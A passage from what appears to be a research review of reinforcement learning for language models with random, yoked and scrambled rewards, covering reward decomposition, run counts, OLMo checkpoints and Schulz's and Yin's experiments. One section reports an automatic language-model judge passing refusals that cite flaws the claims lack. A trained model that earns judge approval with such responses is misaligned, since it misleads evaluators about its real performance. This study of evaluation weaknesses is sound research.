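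The test crossed two rewards (ground truth and majority vote) with two prior strengths (0.80 and 0.35). It also varied whether training discarded groups whose responses were all correct or all incorrect, which made almost no difference. The interaction between reward and prior strength was −0.089, about three times the limit, so the additivity assumption failed. The terms still add up to the total gain, but the reward-design term applies only to the model it was measured on.

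The limit is more lenient than it looks. The published effects fit a common convention in which the interaction is a quarter of the difference in the effect of reward design between the two prior strengths. An interaction of 0.03 would then correspond to a 12-point difference, far more than the 5.7 and 2.0 points in the Qwen example. Gao also gives the interaction as 0.385 times the effect of reward type, but the published numbers give a ratio of 0.98. The 0.385 is the ratio to the effect of prior strength, and the assumption fails with either ratio.

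Passing this test would not be enough to show that the terms are causes within a single model. Updating the model would also have to contribute the same amount under every reward. The Qwen results suggest it does not, because switching from prose to code accounted for most of the gain under random rewards but not under ground-truth rewards. The 21.4 points gained with random rewards are therefore probably not part of the 29.1 points gained with ground-truth rewards.

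Under another of Gao's rules, an estimate is precise enough to report as a single figure only if the 95% confidence interval for elicitation excludes zero. The estimate passed at a prior strength of 0.80, where elicitation was 9.3 points (95% interval 8.8 to 9.7), and failed at 0.25, where it was 0.6 points (−0.2 to 1.3). But the second interval is only 1.5 points wide, so it is fairly precise evidence that elicitation was close to zero. The rule treats a small effect as an uncertain one. The result at 0.25 is also hard to reconcile with the table, where elicitation is clearly negative at 0.20 and 0.35.

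### How well the simulator matches real training

Gao describes two further simulator runs as re-audits of published results. One simulates models like Qwen-Math (prior strength 0.80), and the other simulates models like OLMo and Llama (0.35). In the Qwen-Math run, elicitation accounts for 98% of the gap between ground-truth and random rewards. In the real Qwen2.5-Math-7B results, it accounts for 74% of the gap (5.7 of 7.7 points).

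The null effect is much further off, never exceeding 0.3 points in the simulator compared with 21.4 points for the real model. The simulator has only one number per problem, so it has no answer formats, repetition or code habits that random updates could change. It can show how majority voting depends on the starting model's ability, but not why random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

The real training runs were small. Besides the Llama model, Gao trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, whose score rose by 14 points:

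14 = 0 + 4 + 10

Both models trained for 80 steps, with six responses per question. Elicitation was positive for Qwen and negative for Llama, which Gao takes as confirmation that majority voting helps strong models and hurts weak ones. But the test had only 50 questions, so each was worth two percentage points. The difference in sign comes from Qwen getting two more questions right and Llama getting one fewer. Gao acknowledges noise of a few points and relies on the direction of each effect instead of its size, but with differences this small, the direction could easily be wrong too.

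The Llama model was also supposed to be the weaker of the two, but it started at 50%, above Qwen's 44%. Gao also sampled six answers from the same Llama model, without any training, on each of 24 GSM8K problems. Taking the most common answer raised accuracy from 35.4% to 45.8%, which does not fit the explanation that majority-vote training hurt this model because its majority answers were wrong.

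### How many training runs each condition needs

The random-reward score appears in two terms with opposite signs, so chance variation in that score raises one term and lowers the other by the same amount. If the random-reward copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had scored five points lower, the null effect would be 16.4 points and elicitation 10.7, and the total would be the same. Random-reward runs are especially prone to chance variation because each follows its own sequence of coin tosses.

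Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives a standard formula for the number of runs needed in each condition:

n ≈ 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the final score across training runs with different random seeds, and Δ is the true difference between the conditions. The two constants are set for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In Verma's experiments σ was about five points, so detecting a five-point difference would take 16 runs per condition. Detecting a three-point difference would take 44, and a two-point difference 99.

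If σ were the same for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, confirming the 5.7 points of elicitation would take about a dozen runs per condition, and confirming the 2.0 points of reward design would take nearly a hundred per condition. Those 200 or so runs would take more than six months on eight A100 processors at the speed Shao and colleagues reported. They show one training curve per reward for the main comparison, so the split between the last two terms is very uncertain.

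A trained model's score can vary from one test to the next. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models with 20 sampling seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in single-attempt scores, with the largest variation on small tests. Averaging over many attempts removes most of this noise, but only new training runs can show how much results vary from one training run to another.

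Having very few runs also limits what a significance test can show. One exact test pairs the runs and calculates how often differences at least as large as those observed would arise if each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. Two pairs have only four possible combinations of signs, so the two-sided p-value cannot be below 0.5. *Probe with Participation Trophies* had two ground-truth runs per checkpoint, so even a gap of about 83 points between ground-truth and random rewards had a p-value of 0.5. With five pairs, the lowest possible one-sided p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03.

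### Comparing models on the same questions

All four conditions should use the same test questions, and the analysis should compare the models question by question. Suppose one model scores 76.5% and another 78.5% on 500 questions. If they had answered different sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 points. On a shared set, only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If there are 50 such questions and the second model is right on 30 of them, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points, although a two-point difference would still not be a clear result.

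An interval for each term should resample both training runs and questions, because results vary with both. In *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that process images and text, three runs of one model gave standard deviations below half a point. All three used the same questions, so these deviations don't measure how much the score would change with another set. Resampling only the questions leaves out variation between training runs.

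Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model with one of two rewards, one based on a programming benchmark's original tests and the other on a much larger set of additional tests. Both conditions used the same tasks, five seeds, 400 training steps and computing budget. On 292 tasks not used in training, the larger test set gave a gain of 0.20 points, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74.

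The interval is for the difference between the models, since separate intervals for each model could overlap even when the difference is clear. Before training, Zhang had chosen 1.5 points as the largest difference that would count as harmless, and the whole interval lies below it. The result rules out a loss larger than that from the original tests in this experiment, but it does not show that the two rewards were equally good.

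The frozen condition involves no training, but it needs the same prompt, sampling settings, length limit and answer extractor as the others. Verma describes a 14-billion-parameter model that appeared to gain 16.7 points from training when it always chose the most likely next token, but lost 23.6 points when the test allowed it to reason at length before answering.

### Choosing when to compare the models

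The length of training can also change the decomposition. At step 150, the Qwen2.5-Math-7B figures from Shao and colleagues give

28.8 = 15.6 + 11.4 + 1.8

At step 150, the total gain is within half a point of its value at step 300, but elicitation is twice as large because the random-reward copy had not yet improved as much. Combining the majority-vote score from step 300 with the random-reward score from step 150 would give 11.5 points of elicitation instead of 5.7.

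Before training, researchers should choose the step at which they will compare the conditions. Otherwise, they should select checkpoints by the same rule in every condition, using a separate set of questions. Picking each condition's best test score favours the condition whose scores fluctuate most, which is often the random-reward condition, and small tests increase this bias. Verma reports a checkpoint that scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions but only 55.6% on a larger test of 500.

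Copies trained for the same number of steps may still have learned from different numbers of questions, because more questions produce an update under random rewards than under ground-truth rewards. Recording how many questions produced an update in each condition would show how much of the accuracy difference between conditions could come from the amount of training.

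## Random rewards applied to successive OLMo checkpoints

Differences between model families make it hard to tell why random rewards help some models and not others. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Yu Mao and colleagues avoid this problem by applying random rewards to successive checkpoints of a single model, OLMo-2-7B, which all have the same architecture and size. They use the results to measure how much each checkpoint can improve without feedback on which answers are right.

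### Whether a probe finds knowledge or learns the task

The method addresses an old problem in the study of neural networks. To find out what a model has learned, researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the model's internal activity. Because the probe learns from labelled examples, a high score could mean either that the model already distinguishes nouns from verbs or that the probe learned to do so from its labels.

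Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell these apart. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, drawn from the same 45 labels as the real parts of speech, and kept that label wherever the word appeared. Grammar is no help with this task, so a probe can do well only by memorising the label for each word. They then calculated

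selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more complex probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Because the complex probe can learn almost any labelling of the words, its high score on the real labels is weaker evidence about ELMo.

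Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the choice between finding structure and learning the task. They argue that a probe should estimate how much information the model's activity carries about grammar, and that the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. But by this standard, the model's activity can't contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does, so they conclude that researchers also need to define how easy the information is to extract.

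An arithmetic question already determines its answer, so training can't add information about the answer, but it can make the answer easier for the model to compute. Mao and colleagues want to measure how much easier this can get without giving the model any labels.

### Why a coin toss carries no information about correctness

Let R be the reward for a response, C whether the response is correct, X the question and H everything that has happened in training so far. If the reward is a coin toss that does not depend on the question, the response or the history, then

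I(R; C | H, X) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Someone who knew only the question and the training history would learn nothing from the reward about whether the response was right.

In the theorem, Mao and colleagues also prove that changing the answer key would not affect training. They imagine two runs with identical random draws but different answer keys. Both runs start with the same weights, so the model writes the same first response in each. The coin toss does not depend on the key, so both responses get the same reward and produce the same update. The two models are therefore still identical when they write their second response, and so on until the end of training.

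The theorem does not rule out learning from the questions or from the model's own responses, and it covers only the training itself. Picking the best of eight trained models by test score uses the answer key and can convey up to log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. Mao and colleagues point out that even one bit is enough to choose between a perfect model and a poor one. They also chose their learning rate after 1,224 exploratory runs, and they acknowledge that the theorem does not undo the effect of choices made with the help of correct answers.

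### Reachability

Mao and colleagues define reachability as the highest average performance that a model can attain with a given amount of training and a given set of allowed training methods:

Reach_B(θ₀) = sup over A of E_U[J(A_B(θ₀; U))]

θ₀ is the starting checkpoint, B is the training budget, A is a training method and J is the score on the task. U stands for all the chance events in a run, such as the coin tosses. The formula averages the score over these events for each method and then takes the best method ("sup" means the upper limit).

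Trying every method is impossible, so the researchers measure the average gain from one of them:

Δ_rand = E_U[score after training with random rewards] − starting score

A method's average gain over runs can't exceed that of the best allowed method, so it gives a lower limit on what the checkpoint could gain. A small average gain doesn't show that the checkpoint has little to gain, because another method that ignores correctness might work better. The best result from several runs doesn't estimate reachability, because the formula for reachability uses an average over runs.

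### Three stages on synthetic arithmetic

OLMo-2-7B was pretrained on 3,896 billion tokens, mostly web text. It then went through mid-training, a shorter phase with more carefully chosen text, some of it aimed at particular tasks. Mao and colleagues tested 25 checkpoints from pretraining and 12 from mid-training.

The main task used 1,000 arithmetic word problems generated from templates, with 200 of them set aside for testing. Each training run had 500 steps, with one question and four rollouts per step. Each checkpoint had four runs with ground-truth rewards and eight with random rewards. Three of the checkpoints illustrate the proposed stages.

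| Checkpoint | Stage | Starting score | Mean gain with ground-truth rewards | Mean gain with random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens into pretraining | Dormant | 0.5% | +0.4 points | +0.5 points |
| End of pretraining | Receptive | 2.5% | +79.5 points | +4.3 points |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | Autodidactic (self-taught) | 13.5% | +85.9 points | +26.8 points |

The 26.8-point gain comes from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. The other four ended between 2.5% and 17.5%.

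A checkpoint's starting score poorly predicts how it will respond to training. The model scored 3.5% both after 462 billion tokens and after 839 billion. Ground-truth training raised the earlier checkpoint to an average of 5.3% and the later one to 31.1%. The size of this difference is uncertain because each checkpoint had only four runs, but every run of the later checkpoint scored higher than every run of the earlier one.

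When rewards start to help depends on the task. Ground-truth training raised the 462-billion-token checkpoint from 3.0% to about 97% on questions that required combining facts about invented people, such as where someone's teacher lives. On arithmetic, no run from the same checkpoint exceeded 8.5%. On Python programming, ground-truth rewards had little effect until mid-training. In OLMo-3-7B, a newer model, random rewards produced large average gains in arithmetic only at the latest mid-training checkpoint tested.

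Because the arithmetic problems are new, memorised test questions can't explain these results. But OLMo-2's mid-training data contained many problems of the same kind, including the training questions from GSM8K. Random rewards therefore began to produce large gains when the model had started training on this type of problem. The random-reward runs also had an extra term in the training objective that the ground-truth runs lacked, so the comparison between rewards isn't perfectly matched.

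### How consistent the mid-training gains are

The gain of 26.8 points is the largest among the twelve mid-training checkpoints. The mean gains and counts in the table below come from the published scores of individual runs.

| Tokens into mid-training | Starting score | Mean gain with random rewards | Best of eight runs | Runs ending at 5% or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 13.5% | +26.8 | 77.5% | 2 |
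| 9 billion | 19.0% | +3.6 | 78.0% | 3 |
| 13 billion | 19.0% | −11.8 | 20.0% | 5 |
| 17 billion | 19.5% | −8.3 | 28.5% | 4 |
| 21 billion | 26.0% | +13.3 | 89.5% | 1 |
| 26 billion | 23.5% | −8.8 | 32.5% | 1 |
| 30 billion | 15.5% | +1.0 | 51.5% | 3 |
| 34 billion | 14.5% | +9.4 | 40.5% | 0 |
| 38 billion | 21.0% | +1.5 | 82.0% | 2 |
| 42 billion | 11.5% | +20.4 | 81.5% | 3 |
| 47 billion | 18.5% | +3.4 | 67.5% | 2 |
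| 50 billion | 20.5% | −6.7 | 23.5% | 1 |

The mean gain exceeds ten points at three of the twelve mid-training checkpoints and is negative at four. The average across all twelve is 3.7 points, slightly less than the 4.3 points at the end of pretraining, which Mao and colleagues count as a weak response. By their measure, mid-training as a whole is not clearly a new stage.

Random-reward runs from mid-training checkpoints had more spread-out results than those from pretraining checkpoints. Of the 96 mid-training runs, 15 ended at 50% or above, compared with none of the 200 pretraining runs. Another 27 of the mid-training runs ended at 5% or below, even though every mid-training checkpoint started above 11%. Several of the paper's figures show the best of the eight runs at each checkpoint, which rises when results spread out, even if the average stays the same.

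Runs that reached high scores also often lost them. Of the 96 mid-training runs, 35 reached 50% at one of the scheduled tests, but fewer than half of those were still at 50% or above at the end. In a separate experiment, Mao and colleagues used ground-truth rewards for the first 50 steps and random rewards for the remaining 450. One run had reached 90.5% by step 100 but ended at 3.0%.

Across all checkpoints, random-reward runs that started from mid-training checkpoints ended 17.3 points higher than those that started from pretraining checkpoints. Most of that difference, 14.9 points, existed before any random rewards were applied.

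The 17.3-point difference has a p-value of 0.008. Mao and colleagues made 12 such comparisons, enough for some low p-values to turn up by chance, so they used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The corrected p-value is 0.094, and none of the 12 comparisons is significant at the usual 5% level.

No comparison could have passed, however large the effect, because the lowest possible p-value with eight pairs of runs is 2/256, or about 0.008, and multiplying it by 12 gives 0.094. So failing the test doesn't show that the differences are due to chance. The 79.5-point gain from ground-truth rewards is hard to attribute to chance, since all four runs ended above 60%. The evidence for a separate stage in which random rewards work is much weaker.

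### Two checkpoints trained on the same rollouts

Chen and colleagues attribute gains from random rewards to the quality of a model's own rollouts. To test whether anything else about the model matters, Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints on the same rollouts with the same coin-toss rewards. One checkpoint was from the end of pretraining and the other from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each generated a set of rollouts, and they trained each checkpoint on each set, with 16 runs for each combination.

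| Source of the rollouts | Checkpoint trained | Starting score | Mean gain | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more on average from either set of rollouts. Since both checkpoints were trained on the same number of wrongly rewarded answers, that number can't explain the difference in their gains. The result leaves open whether Chen and colleagues are right about ordinary training, where each model learns from its own responses.

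With rollouts from the end of pretraining, the mid-training checkpoint gained 3.9 points more on average, but this advantage disappears without the pair that includes the 80.0% run. The checkpoint gained more in only six of the 16 pairs and less in nine, with one tie. With the mid-training rollouts, it gained more in 11 of 16 pairs, and its average advantage of 10.7 points does not depend on a single run.

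Mao and colleagues specified six tests before the experiment, and only one was significant after correction. In that test, which used rollouts from the end of pretraining, the mid-training checkpoint's score changed by a larger absolute amount (corrected p = 0.044). The mid-training checkpoint did not gain significantly more with either set of rollouts (corrected p = 0.84 for both). The evidence that the later checkpoint is easier to change is therefore stronger than the evidence that random rewards improve it more.

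The experiment is also relevant to the dispute about clipping. Without clipping, the mid-training checkpoint gained more than ten points in nine of its 32 runs. An earlier set of 30 random-reward runs had clipping enabled, but it never took effect because no token's probability moved far enough. Five of those runs still gained more than ten points. Individual runs can therefore improve without clipping, as Shao and colleagues also found.

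### Questions made of random tokens

Random updates cancel out on average in the weights, but their effect on behaviour may not. For a smooth measure of behaviour f and a small learning rate η, Mao and colleagues give the average change from one simple update as approximately

(η² / 2) × tr(∇²f × C)

∇²f describes how f curves as the weights change, and C describes how widely the random updates vary in each direction. The trace, tr, adds up their combined effect over all directions, and the result can be positive or negative. The training questions affect this result because they determine what the model writes, and therefore which weights the updates change.

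The researchers trained the last mid-training checkpoint on five kinds of input to see how much the questions matter. Four included the usual instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. The fifth was only a string of random tokens. The researchers tested the model each time on real arithmetic problems with the instruction, on which it scored 20.5% before this training.

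| Training question | Maths instruction | Runs | Best final score | Mean final score | Gained over 10 points | Ended at 5% or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problem | Yes | 32 | 78.0% | 14.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Arithmetic problem with its words shuffled | Yes | 16 | 55.5% | 15.6% | 2 | 6 |
| Unrelated exam question | Yes | 16 | 86.5% | 23.3% | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens | Yes | 32 | 68.5% | 17.5% | 4 | 8 |
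| Random tokens | No | 32 | 23.0% | 20.4% | 0 | 0 |

With the instruction, one run trained on random tokens reached 68.5%, while no run without it scored above 23% at any scheduled test. A model can therefore improve greatly at arithmetic without training on arithmetic problems or information about correct answers. Mao and colleagues suggest that the instruction brings out useful habits, which some random updates then strengthen.

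On average, random tokens with the instruction left the model at 17.5%, three points below where it started, and twice as many runs collapsed as gained more than ten points. Scores changed by an average of 12.6 points in either direction with the instruction and 1.1 points without it. This difference remains significant after correction for all 290 of the study's exploratory tests. The difference in the number of large gains, four with the instruction and none without it, is not significant even before correction.

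A simpler explanation for the instruction's effect is that the test also uses it, so training with it directly changes how the model responds to the test prompt. Training without the instruction changed the weights by a similar amount, by one rough measure, but those changes may mostly affect how the model continues random text. The two sets of random tokens also differed slightly, since only the set without the instruction excluded digits and words such as "answer" and "solve".

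Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, found a similar pattern with real questions. They used random rewards to train a version of OLMo 3 that had already been trained on example answers. With 100 maths prompts, its GSM8K score fell from 86% to about 32%, while its scores for general knowledge and following instructions fell by only two or three points. With 10,000 mixed prompts, all three scores collapsed, which suggests that random rewards do the most damage on the kinds of prompts used in training.

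Clay and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. It improved with 100 maths prompts, but with 10,000 everyday chat prompts it barely improved on one maths test and got worse on another. They conclude that random rewards help only when the prompts are narrow and the model already tends towards the right answers. In both experiments, the narrow set was also a hundred times smaller, so the model saw each prompt more often, which makes it hard to separate the effect of variety from that of repetition.

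### Better arithmetic or a better way of answering

Mao and colleagues mainly used a lenient scorer, which looks for an answer in several forms and, if it finds none, takes the last number in the response. They also report strict scores, which count an answer only if it is on the marked line specified in the instruction. All 15 mid-training runs that ended at 50% or above under lenient scoring fell below 50% under strict scoring, and 11 scored zero. These models gave more correct answers but mostly ignored the requested format.

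The lenient scorer can also make a starting score too low. Some checkpoints answer the question and then generate another one, and the scorer may take a number from the second question as the answer. In the experiment with identical rollouts, the researchers cut the responses off at the next "Question:" and rescored them.

| Checkpoint | Original starting score | Starting score after cutting | Mean score after training, with cutting |
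|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 2.5% | 41.5% | 21.2% to 28.8% |
| Mid-training | 13.5% | 14.5% | 38.4% to 39.3% |

(The ranges cover the two sources of rollouts.)

With this change, the earlier checkpoint starts far ahead of the later one. If its ground-truth runs would score about the same with or without the change, its 79.5-point gain shrinks to about 40 points, and the rest comes from the model no longer running on into another question.

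The mid-training checkpoint still improves by about 24 points under the new scoring, so the original scorer did not create its gains. But even after random-reward training, its average score is slightly below what the model could already achieve at the end of pretraining. The share of its responses that used a standard answer marker fell from 93.5% to about half during random-reward training. Mid-training may have taught the model a way of answering that suited these problems badly, and random updates may have sometimes moved it away from that habit. This explanation is tentative because Mao and colleagues have not validated the new scoring rule.

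They accept that the gains may be superficial and that the model may merely have found a more reliable way to produce correct answers. They still consider this a capability, but say it does not show the kind of knowledge that would give consistent answers to equivalent questions. They suggest that future work test this consistency directly and check whether random-reward training changes how many problems the model can solve in repeated attempts.

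## Yoked rewards and scrambled pairings as matched controls

Random rewards remove the link to correctness, but they also change how often rewards arrive. Yoking and scrambling are stricter controls because they keep the amount of reward or training material the same and break only its connection to the answers. Yoking gives one copy of the model the rewards that another copy received, and scrambling assigns rewards or training answers to the wrong items.

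### Yoking in animal experiments

Psychologists developed yoking to solve a similar problem in animal learning research. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, look back on the best-known example, which Seligman and Maier published in 1967. Dogs in one group could end each electric shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in a second group received shocks that started and stopped at the same time as those of a partner in the first group, but pressing its own panel did nothing. A third group received no shocks.

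Later, all the dogs could escape a shock by jumping over a low barrier. The dogs that had been able to stop the earlier shocks learned to escape as well as dogs that had never been shocked, but most of the yoked dogs did not learn to escape. Both shocked groups had received identical shocks, so the shocks alone could not explain why the yoked dogs failed.

Baratta and colleagues say an animal has control over an outcome when the outcome's probability depends on whether the animal acts. A yoked dog has no control, because the outcome is equally likely whether or not it acts.

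The group without shocks is also needed. In later experiments, shocks reduced rats' preference for sugar water whether or not the rats could stop them. If researchers had compared only yoked and unshocked rats, they would have wrongly attributed this effect to the yoked rats' lack of control over the shocks.

*Pavlovian Conditioning and Its Proper Control Procedures* (Rescorla, 1967) dealt with the same issue in experiments where a signal, such as a tone, predicts a shock. Rescorla proposed a control in which the signal and the shock occur independently (*This Week's Citation Classic*, 1983). A random reward is more like this control than like yoking, because it doesn't depend on the model's output and doesn't reproduce what another subject received.

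### Twin copies that receive the same rewards

Marc-André Schulz applied yoking to language models in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, where plasticity means how fast a model learns from further training. The main model was Qwen3-0.6B, and Schulz trained only parts of its last four layers.

In the first experiment, the model plays a text game in which it chooses A or B twice, so there are four possible sequences. Schulz first taught the model to answer BA and then trained pairs of identical copies for 64 updates, with eight plays per update. The contingent copy in each pair received a reward with probability 0.9 after BA and 0.1 after any other sequence. The yoked copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both copies lost 0.2 each time they chose B first, a penalty that represented the effort of pressing the panel.

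The contingent copies answered BA in 4,039 of their 4,096 plays, so both twins received a reward in about 89% of plays. At that rate, all eight rewards in an update are equal about 39% of the time, and equal rewards do not favour any answer over another. A yoked copy has the same share of these uninformative updates as its twin. If a fair coin decided the rewards, the share would be less than 1%.

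Schulz then cleared the prompt and reset the optimiser, so that only the weights carried over, and trained each copy on a new version of the game with different answer tokens. Each of the four sequences was the target in a separate run. Performance was the expected reward minus the expected cost. A copy's gain was its average performance during the new training minus its performance at the start.

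The contingent copies gained 4.02 points more than their yoked twins (95% interval 2.76 to 5.16), and the difference was positive in all eight pairs. The contingent copies learned faster, but after 16 updates both groups had reached the same level, close to the maximum.

On the two targets that repeat the same answer, the contingent copies were initially less likely than their twins to give the target sequence, by 2.36 and 0.88 points. Four updates later they were ahead by 9.66 and 12.21 points, so a higher starting point does not explain their lead.

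The overall result held in two replications. The difference was 3.02 points with eight new starting checkpoints and 3.90 points with four checkpoints of the larger Qwen3-1.7B. But in the first replication, the difference was only 0.61 points when the target was the rewarded sequence reversed, and the interval included zero. All the copies had kept practising that reversed sequence in a second game, so they already produced it often.

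### A benefit of control or harm from its absence

Schulz trained reference copies, which practised the second game like all the other copies but did no reward learning, to find out whether control had helped the contingent copies or lack of control had harmed the yoked ones. On the new task, contingent copies gained 3.81 points more than the reference copies (3.29 to 4.34), while yoked copies gained 0.56 points more (−0.22 to 1.50). The difference between contingent and yoked copies was therefore mostly a benefit of control.

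This comparison may hide some harm from the uninformative rewards. The yoked copies learned to avoid the penalty for choosing B first, and the new game had the same penalty, so what they learned could have offset the harm.

The dogs, by contrast, did worse when yoked than when unshocked, and those with control did no better than unshocked dogs. Seligman and Maier originally proposed that the yoked dogs had learned that their actions made no difference, and the researchers expected uncontrollable food to have a similar effect. Baratta and colleagues now argue that prolonged shock causes passivity by itself and that animals with control learn to overcome it. The language-model result fits the newer view that the important learning happens in the subject with control, but the biological explanation does not carry over because the copies received no shocks.

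Control also changed what the copies practised. The yoked copies gave the rewarded sequence in only 634 plays, and gave AA, which avoided the penalty, in 2,369. To measure the effect of practice, Schulz trained further copies on the contingent copies' answers, in the same order, by supervised learning without the individual rewards. These copies gained 3.35 points more than the reference copies, 88% of the contingent copies' advantage. Most of the benefit in this experiment could therefore have come from practising the same answer repeatedly.

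Schulz also forecast each copy's learning from its weights before training it on the new task, using the copy's starting answers and its Jacobian, a matrix that describes how small changes in the weights change the answers. The forecast differences between the twins were 3.08 to 5.39 points across the four targets, and the observed differences were 3.27 to 5.39. When the forecast used the same Jacobian for both twins but kept their own starting answers, the predicted differences almost disappeared. The advantage therefore came from how each training step changed the answers, which an ordinary test of the model would not measure.

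### The same answers with the rewards reassigned

In Experiment 2, Schulz wrote all the answers in advance so that both copies would get the same practice. The two copies in each of the 16 pairs trained on the same answers in the same order. In every update, two of the eight plays had the answer BA, and two plays received a reward. The contingent copy was rewarded for the two BA plays, and the other copy was rewarded for two plays chosen without regard to the answers. Neither copy paid a cost.

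The second copy's rewards were scrambled rather than yoked, since they matched its twin's in number but not in order. The training algorithm compares each play's reward with the average of the other seven:

rewarded play: 1 − 1/7 ≈ +0.86

unrewarded play: 0 − 2/7 ≈ −0.29

In the contingent copy, every BA play gets +0.86. In the other copy, a BA play gets a reward only a quarter of the time, so the average push is

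0.25 × 0.86 − 0.75 × 0.29 ≈ 0

The new task had three answer options and required three answers in a row. Schulz trained both copies on it by supervised learning and averaged performance over the first eight updates. The contingent copies' probability of giving the correct sequence rose by 8.67 points more than that of their paired copies (7.71 to 9.45), and the difference was positive in all 16 pairs. Practice on different answers cannot explain this result.

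The experiment compared the two kinds of copy only with each other, so the gap between them could include some harm from scrambled rewards. The contingent copy's updates also pushed its answers in a consistent direction, while the scrambled copy's updates largely cancelled out. Schulz leaves open whether later learning benefits from rewards that depend on the answers or from any training that pushes consistently in one direction. The copies trained on replayed answers in Experiment 1 suggest that consistent training is what helps, because they had it without the individual rewards.

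If the effect holds in larger models, a noisy reward could slow later learning as well as learning on the current task. Schulz proposes testing this by randomly reassigning rewards for a growing share of the prompts in a real training run. So far the evidence comes from two small models playing button games, and both had learned the rewarded sequence before the experiment began.

### Scrambled answers that made a model worse

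Scrambling the answers themselves can do much more damage. In *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, Yin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to notice when evidence does not support a causal claim, for example because an analysis ignores people who did not respond to a survey. The model first went through a supervised stage on 1,063 prompts with example answers, then 60 steps of GRPO in which another language model judged its responses. For a second copy, Yin shuffled the example answers among the prompts.

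Two tests used unsupported claims, with instructions to act on the analysis in one and to evaluate it in the other. A third test used 281 sound claims to check whether the models refused everything. The comparison also included R1-Distill-14B, a general reasoning model without the special training.

| Model | Correct refusals when told to act | Correct refusals when asked to evaluate | Refusals of sound claims |
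|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25% | 75% to 85% | 8.9% |
| General reasoning model | 10% | 60% to 75% | 28.5% |
| Trained on correct pairs | 100% | 100% | 1.1% |
| Trained on scrambled pairs | 5% | 7.5% | 91.1% |

(The ranges come from two separate rating sessions.)

Yin had predicted that scrambled training would leave results within ten points of the starting model's. Instead, correct refusals fell by 20 points when the model had to act on the analysis and by about 70 when it had to evaluate it.

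Supervised training on scrambled pairs pushes a model toward the answers in its training set, whereas updates from random rewards cancel on average. After shuffling, the prompt gives no information about the answer, so the best general prediction is the overall mix of answers in the training set. If 80% of those answers were refusals, a copy that learned the mix would refuse 80% of claims, whether or not they were sound. A training set made up mostly of refusals could therefore explain the 91.1%.

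The scrambled copy refused almost every sound claim, so it is still odd that it correctly refused so few unsupported ones. An automatic judge scored the responses to sound claims, while separate language-model sessions rated the responses to unsupported claims without being told which model wrote them. On the unsupported claims, the automatic judge marked 56.2% of the scrambled copy's responses as correct, and the masked sessions marked only 5.0%. A copy trained on answers to other prompts might refuse a claim by citing a flaw the claim does not have, and a judge that checks mainly for a refusal could accept that response.

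Yin calls the automatic judge untrustworthy on this material, so the 91.1% figure is uncertain. The masked ratings are better evidence of harm. The judge used the same model that provided the rewards during training, and an experiment that relied on it alone would have missed most of the damage.

The scrambling also affected only the supervised stage. Yin changed the order of the prompts for GRPO but kept each one paired with its correct target behaviour. The scrambled copy therefore had 60 steps of training with correctly matched targets and still performed badly. GRPO may have had few reward differences to learn from. If the copy refused each sound claim 91.1% of the time, all four rollouts would be refusals in about 69% of groups, and those groups would produce no update if the judge gave the refusals equal rewards.

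Reinforcement learning made no measurable difference to the correctly trained copy either, because that copy had already reached 100% after supervised training. The results are therefore evidence about the effect of scrambling the training answers rather than the rewards.

In another control, Yin kept the correct pairs but added the criterion for judging each claim to the training prompts. The model trained this way still scored 95% to 97.5% on prompts without the criterion, which supports the view that the broken pairings caused the collapse.

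The study has a single author, and the raters were language models whose versions Yin did not record. The 40 rated responses per model came from only eight templates, so they are not 40 independent tests. The training prompts came from the same families of tasks, and Yin does not document a check for overlap, so the perfect score may not carry over to new kinds of claims. A low score also does not prove that the scrambled copy could no longer recognise a bad argument.

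### Scrambled error information without clear harm

A model can often try again after its program fails a test, sometimes with information about the error. *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) tested whether small code models benefit from the content of that information or only from its form. The main test used 40 programming problems that were hard for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, with four attempts per problem in each condition. A problem counted as solved if at least one attempt passed the public tests.

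The first experiment provided the information in the prompt and kept the weights fixed. In the second, İşcan trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on 1,964 examples that paired tasks and failed programs with their errors.

| Method | Condition | Problems solved out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Real error information, updated during the run | 10 |
| Prompt | The same system without updates | 7 |
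| Prompt | Error information from another problem | 8 |
| Prompt | The same layout without error content | 12 |
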